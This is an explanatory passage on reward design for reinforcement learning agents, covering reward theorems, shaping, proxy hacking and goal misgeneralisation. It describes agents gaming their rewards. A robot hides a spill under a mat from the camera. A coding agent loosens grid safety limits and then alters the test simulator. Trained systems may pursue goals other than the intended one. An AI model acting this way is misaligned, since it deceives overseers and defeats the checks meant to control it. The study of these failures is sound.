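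Combining goals is different from combining behaviours. Suppose a rat knows the best route to a large cheese and a small blue one, and the best route to the same large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may take it straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals and then plan a new route. Temporal logic makes combining the goals easy, because "and" joins any two formulas, but the agent may then need a separate memory state for every pair of states in the two formulas' automata.

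## When a designer's preferences match what the agent maximises

The Markov Reward Theorem is about an agent with its own preferences, but most agents get their rewards from someone else. For example, an office manager who wants cans collected writes a program that scores a robot, and the robot tries to maximise the score. Bowling and colleagues call this setting "objective goals" and adapt the theorem to it.

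### What the theorem guarantees

The designer and the agent receive separate streams of observations. For example, the manager may watch the whole office on camera while the robot sees only what is in front of it, and the manager's observations may include the robot's actions. The manager's histories are sequences of the manager's own observations, and the manager's goal is a ranking of lotteries over those histories. The theorem then gives a reward r(o) and a discount γ(o) for each observation o the manager can make.

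The guarantee is that these rewards put policies in the same order as the manager does. It holds under the following conditions:

- The manager's preferences over the manager's own histories satisfy all five axioms.
- The manager judges a policy only by the histories it leads to, and prefers one policy to another if its n-step histories are better for every n from some step onwards.
- Whoever computes the reward does so from the manager's observations, using the r and γ that the theorem gives.
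- The agent maximises the sum of those rewards with that discount and no other.

The manager may keep a record of things that the robot doesn't, such as whether the robot has fetched the key. The rewards would still rank policies correctly, but the robot might need some memory of its own to follow the best one.

### Rewards that arrive already discounted

A designer could send the reward and the discount as two separate signals. Bowling and colleagues instead have the designer discount each reward before sending it, because a standard agent receives only one number per step. The reward on step i is

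γ(o₁) × γ(o₂) × … × γ(oᵢ₋₁) × r(oᵢ)

and the agent maximises the plain sum. The designer has to store only one extra number, the product of the discounts so far. The agent doesn't need to know this product to choose well, because it multiplies all future rewards equally.

This arrangement works better in a proof than on a real robot. If the manager's discount is always 0.9, the reward for a can on step 100 is 0.00003, which is too small to learn much from. Every policy would also have an average reward of zero, so an agent that maximises average reward could not rank them. Designers therefore usually send the undiscounted reward r and set γ inside the agent, which works only if the agent uses the designer's γ.

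An agent that discounts rewards a second time effectively uses the product of the two discounts. Suppose a designer with γ = 0.9 sends discounted rewards in the two-choice MDP, and the agent applies its own γ of 0.9. The effective discount is 0.81, which is below the switching point of 0.841, so the agent goes left although the designer prefers right. The table compares this mistake with two mismatches in which the agent receives undiscounted rewards.

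| Designer's objective | Agent's objective | Agent's choice | Worth to the designer | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.9, applied twice | Left | 2.442 | 3.204 |
| Average reward | γ = 0.8 | Left | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| γ = 0.8 | Average reward | Right | 1.218 | 1.487 |

The last row shows that more patience isn't always better. If the designer's discount factor of 0.8 reflects a real 20% chance of closure after each step, an agent that maximises the average waits for a reward that will probably never come. In all three rows, the designer chose the right values of r.

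### Building a reward from comparisons

If a designer's preferences satisfy the axioms, Bowling and colleagues' algorithm can compute the rewards and discounts from the designer's choices. If the manager distinguishes three kinds of step (a can, a blank and a rescue), the algorithm computes a reward and a discount for each.

1. List the empty history, each kind of step on its own, and each kind of step followed by itself.
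2. Ask the manager to compare these histories in pairs, and sort them from worst to best.
3. For each history, find the break-even probability p, at which a lottery between the best history (with probability p) and the worst is exactly as good.
4. Subtract the empty history's p from all the others. The results are the utilities u.
5. Set r(t) = u(t) for each kind of step t.
6. Set γ(t) = [u(t·t) − u(t)] / u(t), provided u(t) isn't zero.

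The last formula follows from the theorem's equation. With invented answers, the results look like this:

| History | Break-even probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Can, can | 1 | 0.297 |
| Can | 0.859 | 0.156 |
| Empty, one blank or two blanks | 0.703 | 0 |
| Rescue | 0.234 | −0.469 |
| Rescue, rescue | 0 | −0.703 |

A can is worth 0.156 and a rescue −0.469, the same 1 to −3 ratio as before. The discount factor is 0.9 after a can and 0.5 after a rescue. Perhaps half of all rescued robots are scrapped, so the manager cares half as much about what would happen after a rescue.

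A blank has zero utility, so we again have to ask about a blank followed by a can. If the break-even probability for that sequence is 0.844, its utility is 0.141, and the discount after a blank is 0.141/0.156, or about 0.9.

Finding a break-even probability takes a series of questions. If each answer halves the range of possible values, ten answers locate p to within 0.001. But few people can judge gambles that finely, and small mistakes change the discount a lot. If the manager gives 0.85 for a single can instead of 0.859, the calculated discount after a can is 1.02, which the theorem doesn't allow.

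The algorithm also assumes that the axioms hold. In the earlier example of a manager who wants exactly two cans, one can is worth 1 and two are worth 2, so the algorithm returns a reward of 1 per can and a discount of 1. A robot with this reward would collect cans without limit. The algorithm missed the problem because none of its queries involved a third can.

### Changing a reward without changing the ranking

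Designers often adjust rewards to make learning easier. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, unless the algorithm adds a bonus for random behaviour, as soft actor-critic does. In that case, multiplying the rewards by ten makes the bonus matter a tenth as much.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best in an endless task with a fixed discount, but it can when runs differ in length. Suppose one way of doing a job takes 3 steps and earns a total of 1, and another takes 5 steps and earns 2. The longer way is better. If the designer subtracts 1 from the reward for each step, perhaps to encourage speed, the totals become −2 and −3, and the shorter way is now better. Adding 1 per step favours longer runs, and may lead the agent to drag the job out.

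Extra rewards can also guide an agent through a long task. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe way to add them, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The first step adds an extra reward of γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second adds γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)], so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, and after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. In an endless task with bounded potentials, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

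An example is the robot that has to fetch a key before opening a door, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for finishing. The potential is 1 once the robot has the key, and 0 before that and at the end. Shaping adds 0.9 for getting the key, −0.1 for each later step with the key, and −1 for finishing. The best route is still worth 0.9 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.81, the same as without shaping. But the robot gets its first reward after one step instead of three, and each step it spends walking in and out of the key room with the key loses 0.1.

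If the robot instead gets a plain bonus of 0.9 for every visit to the key room, fetching the key and finishing is worth 1.71, while walking in and out forever is worth 4.74, so the robot never opens the door. Ng and colleagues proved that any extra reward that isn't potential-based can cause this kind of problem in some environment. The potential has to be zero wherever a run ends, because otherwise a leftover term favours some endings over others.

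Other adjustments can go wrong. For example, an engineer might cap all rewards at 1 to keep learning stable. In the two-choice MDP, this reduces the reward of 2 on the right to 1. The two loops then tie on average reward, and going left has the higher discounted value for every γ.

### Writing the reward down

The theorem shows that a suitable reward exists if the designer's preferences are consistent, but the designer still has to find it. A camera can produce too many different images to compare one by one, so people usually choose a few measurable quantities and give each a weight. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) cites research from 2023 which found that even experts commonly do this by trial and error. The resulting rewards may contain redundant terms or favour behaviour that people dislike.

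Shi and Knox propose a more systematic method. The designer lists the aims of the task, asks why each one matters, and repeats this until only fundamental aims are left. For instance, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then chooses a proxy for each aim, which is something measurable that stands for it, such as the length of a trip in seconds.

Shi and Knox's example for a vehicle uses peak acceleration as a proxy for collisions. This is easy to measure, but a driver sometimes has to brake hard to avoid hitting someone, and the proxy would penalise that. They recognise that an agent may exploit a proxy, and suggest using several different ones, so that the only way to do well on all of them is to do roughly what the designer wants.

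The last step is to find the weights by asking the designer to choose between hypothetical outcomes. Suppose the manager thinks one rescue is as bad as losing somewhere between 0 and 16 cans. If the manager would accept an extra rescue in return for 8 more cans, the true figure is below 8. If the manager would also accept one for 4 cans but not for 2, the figure is between 2 and 4. With more quantities to weigh, each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of quantities.

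This is much quicker than comparing every possible observation. However, it assumes that the designer's preferences are a weighted sum of the chosen quantities and that every answer is correct. If the true figure is 3 and the manager mistakenly refuses 4 cans, the method permanently rules out 3.

Language models can also write rewards. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on 16 simulated robot tasks. In Eureka, an earlier method, a language model writes reward code, then revises it using numerical results from the agents trained on it. The new method, RDA, also has a model watch videos of the trained agents, score each part of the task and describe what went wrong.

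On four tasks with a humanoid robot, RDA and Eureka achieved similar success rates, but RDA's policies followed the instructions more closely. In one task, the robot had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, it threw the package there, which still counted as a success because the measure was only whether the package arrived.

The evidence that RDA's behaviour was better is weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues had a vision-language model, GPT-4.1, rate how well each video matched the instructions. RDA selects rewards using video scores from another vision-language model, so the test resembles what RDA was optimising. Human ratings would be a more independent check.

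A designer can also demonstrate a task and let a program infer the reward, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The same behaviour can fit many rewards, including a reward of zero for everything, under which every policy is optimal. The program also has to assume a discount. Suppose someone with γ = 0.8 goes left in the two-choice MDP, although they value the reward on the right at 2. A program that assumes γ = 0.99 would infer that they value it at no more than 1.04, because with that discount they would have waited for anything larger. An agent trained on that inference could undervalue the reward on the right even if its own discount is correct.

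### When improving the proxy makes things worse

A slightly wrong reward matters only sometimes. Suppose the manager's true penalty for a rescue is 3, but the robot's reward uses a penalty of 1. The table compares four policies that differ in what the robot does when its battery is low. In all four, it searches when the battery is high.

| On a low battery | Cans per step | Rescues per step | Average with a penalty of 3 | Average with a penalty of 1 |
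|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 1.54 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Recharge 20% of the time, otherwise wait | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Search | 1.66 | 0.17 | 1.14 | 1.49 |
| Wait | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Recharging is best under both penalties, so the mistake does no harm if the robot finds the best policy. Any penalty above about 0.69 would make recharging the best choice. But suppose the robot starts by mostly waiting, then learns to search, and training stops there. Its proxy reward will have risen from 1.28 to 1.49, while the manager's true average will have fallen from 1.28 to 1.14.

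Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. They prove that, when the agent can use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, leaving aside rewards that give every policy the same value.

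Changing a policy changes how the agent divides its time in the long run, and those shares of time are the weights in its average reward. If two reward functions put different relative values on two outcomes, some shift in these shares will raise the average under one and lower it under the other. The manager would accept an extra rescue only for more than 3 cans, but the robot would accept one for anything above 1. Any change that gains between 1 and 3 cans per extra rescue therefore raises the robot's score but leaves the manager worse off.

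The two penalties give the same ranking if the agent is limited to the three deterministic policies in the table. Restricting what an agent can do may therefore make a flawed reward safe. The result doesn't show that an agent will find a harmful change, or how harmful that change would be.

### What the designer cannot see

Even a reward that expresses the designer's preferences perfectly can lead to bad results if the designer sees only part of what happens. The theorem ranks policies by the histories the designer observes. Suppose the robot knocks over a cup of coffee. The manager dislikes a spill as much as losing 5 cans, but sees only the spills that happen on camera.

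| Robot's response | Cans lost | Score from the camera | Score if the manager saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the spill | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Clean it up | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Cover it with a mat | 1 | −1 | −6 |

The robot covers the spill. All of the theorem's conditions hold, because the manager's preferences over camera footage are consistent and the reward matches them. But the manager cares about something the footage doesn't show.

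Occasional inspections can help. If the manager lifts the mat with probability q and deducts 5 points for a hidden spill, covering a spill has an expected score of −1 − 5q, so cleaning is better when q is above 20%. If the manager inspects only 10% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points. This works only if the robot can't predict the inspections or interfere with them.

The opposite problem can also occur. If the manager assumes the worst about anything out of view, the robot may waste time making its good work visible. Leon Lang and colleagues analysed both problems for agents trained on people's judgements in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification.

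### Very capable agents

An agent that is better at finding strategies is also better at finding the flaws in its reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because a safety system shuts something down, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could rule out each of these tricks after noticing it, but there may be too many such tricks to rule out in advance.

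The paper's main theorem concerns how much information a safe proxy needs. The true reward and the proxy both depend only on the outcome, which can be a whole history. The agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The theorem uses two baselines:

- The best that an agent could do with no information about its environment or about what the designer wants. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
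- The best that a capable agent could do by maximising a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be much worse, because the agent might rearrange the world into something nobody would choose.

They call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold V†, which lies between these baselines. To reach V†, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

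(1/p) × D

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over the possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability V† differs from one that lands heads with probability q, where q is the mean true reward under the second baseline plus half its standard deviation.

For example, if V† is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If p is one in a trillion, the minimum rises to 500 gigabytes. The requirement grows as p falls because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify enough good outcomes for at least one to be possible.

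The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and the true rewards give no information about which outcomes are attainable. The true rewards of different outcomes are also independent and have the same distribution. So learning that breaking a cup on Monday is bad would give the designer no information about whether breaking one on Tuesday is bad.

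Marklund and colleagues relax the last assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but rewards are still independent across groups. The same bound holds, where p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that p could remain tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

That is plausible for narrow groups but not for broad ones. If "nobody in the building gets hurt" were a group, a capable agent could achieve it with near certainty, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would be only about 4 bits. A defender of the theorem could reply that this group contains many outcomes people would hate for other reasons, so its members don't all have the same reward. How much the theorem applies to real designers therefore depends on how far a judgement about one outcome carries over to others,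 which the theorem assumes without proving.

The paper also proves a more hopeful result for an agent that is penalised for moving away from a harmless default policy. Even if the proxy contains very little information, some combination of proxy and penalty size does better than the default, provided that default policies that look equally good sometimes differ in true value. The proof doesn't show how to find the right penalty. In practice, developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the proxy while the agent acts, which their theorem doesn't cover.

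### What a trained system pursues

A correct reward ranks policies correctly, but the agent still has to find a good policy from limited experience. Suppose the cans are always next to the coffee machine during training. "Go to the cans" and "go to the coffee machine" then produce the same histories, so no reward can distinguish them. A robot that learned to go to the coffee machine will fail in a new office where the cans are by the window.

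Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. They rewarded agents for collecting a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end.

Some researchers think this could be dangerous in much more capable systems. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training may produce a system that searches for ways to achieve its own goal, which may differ from the reward. Such a system could do well throughout training and then pursue that other goal very competently. More careful reward design would not prevent this, because the problem is in what the system learned from the reward.

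The opposing argument is that a trained policy may not pursue any goal in this sense. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then deploy the system with fixed parameters, so the deployed system isn't explicitly maximising anything. Rewards shaped its parameters during training, but it may be closer to a collection of habits. A designer can also vary the training environments more, so that habits based on a coincidence earn less reward. Langosco and colleagues found that this helped in the coin example.

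Marklund and colleagues accept that a system with fixed parameters might still behave as if it were maximising something, and call for research into when such systems are safe. If the habits view is right, a flawed reward is less likely to lead to extreme behaviour, but a correct reward also gives less assurance about what the system will do in situations it didn't meet in training.

An agent that keeps learning after deployment could correct some of these mistakes. The robot that goes to the coffee machine would find no cans there and change its behaviour. But the manager would have to keep sending accurate rewards, and the robot would have more time to find any errors in them.
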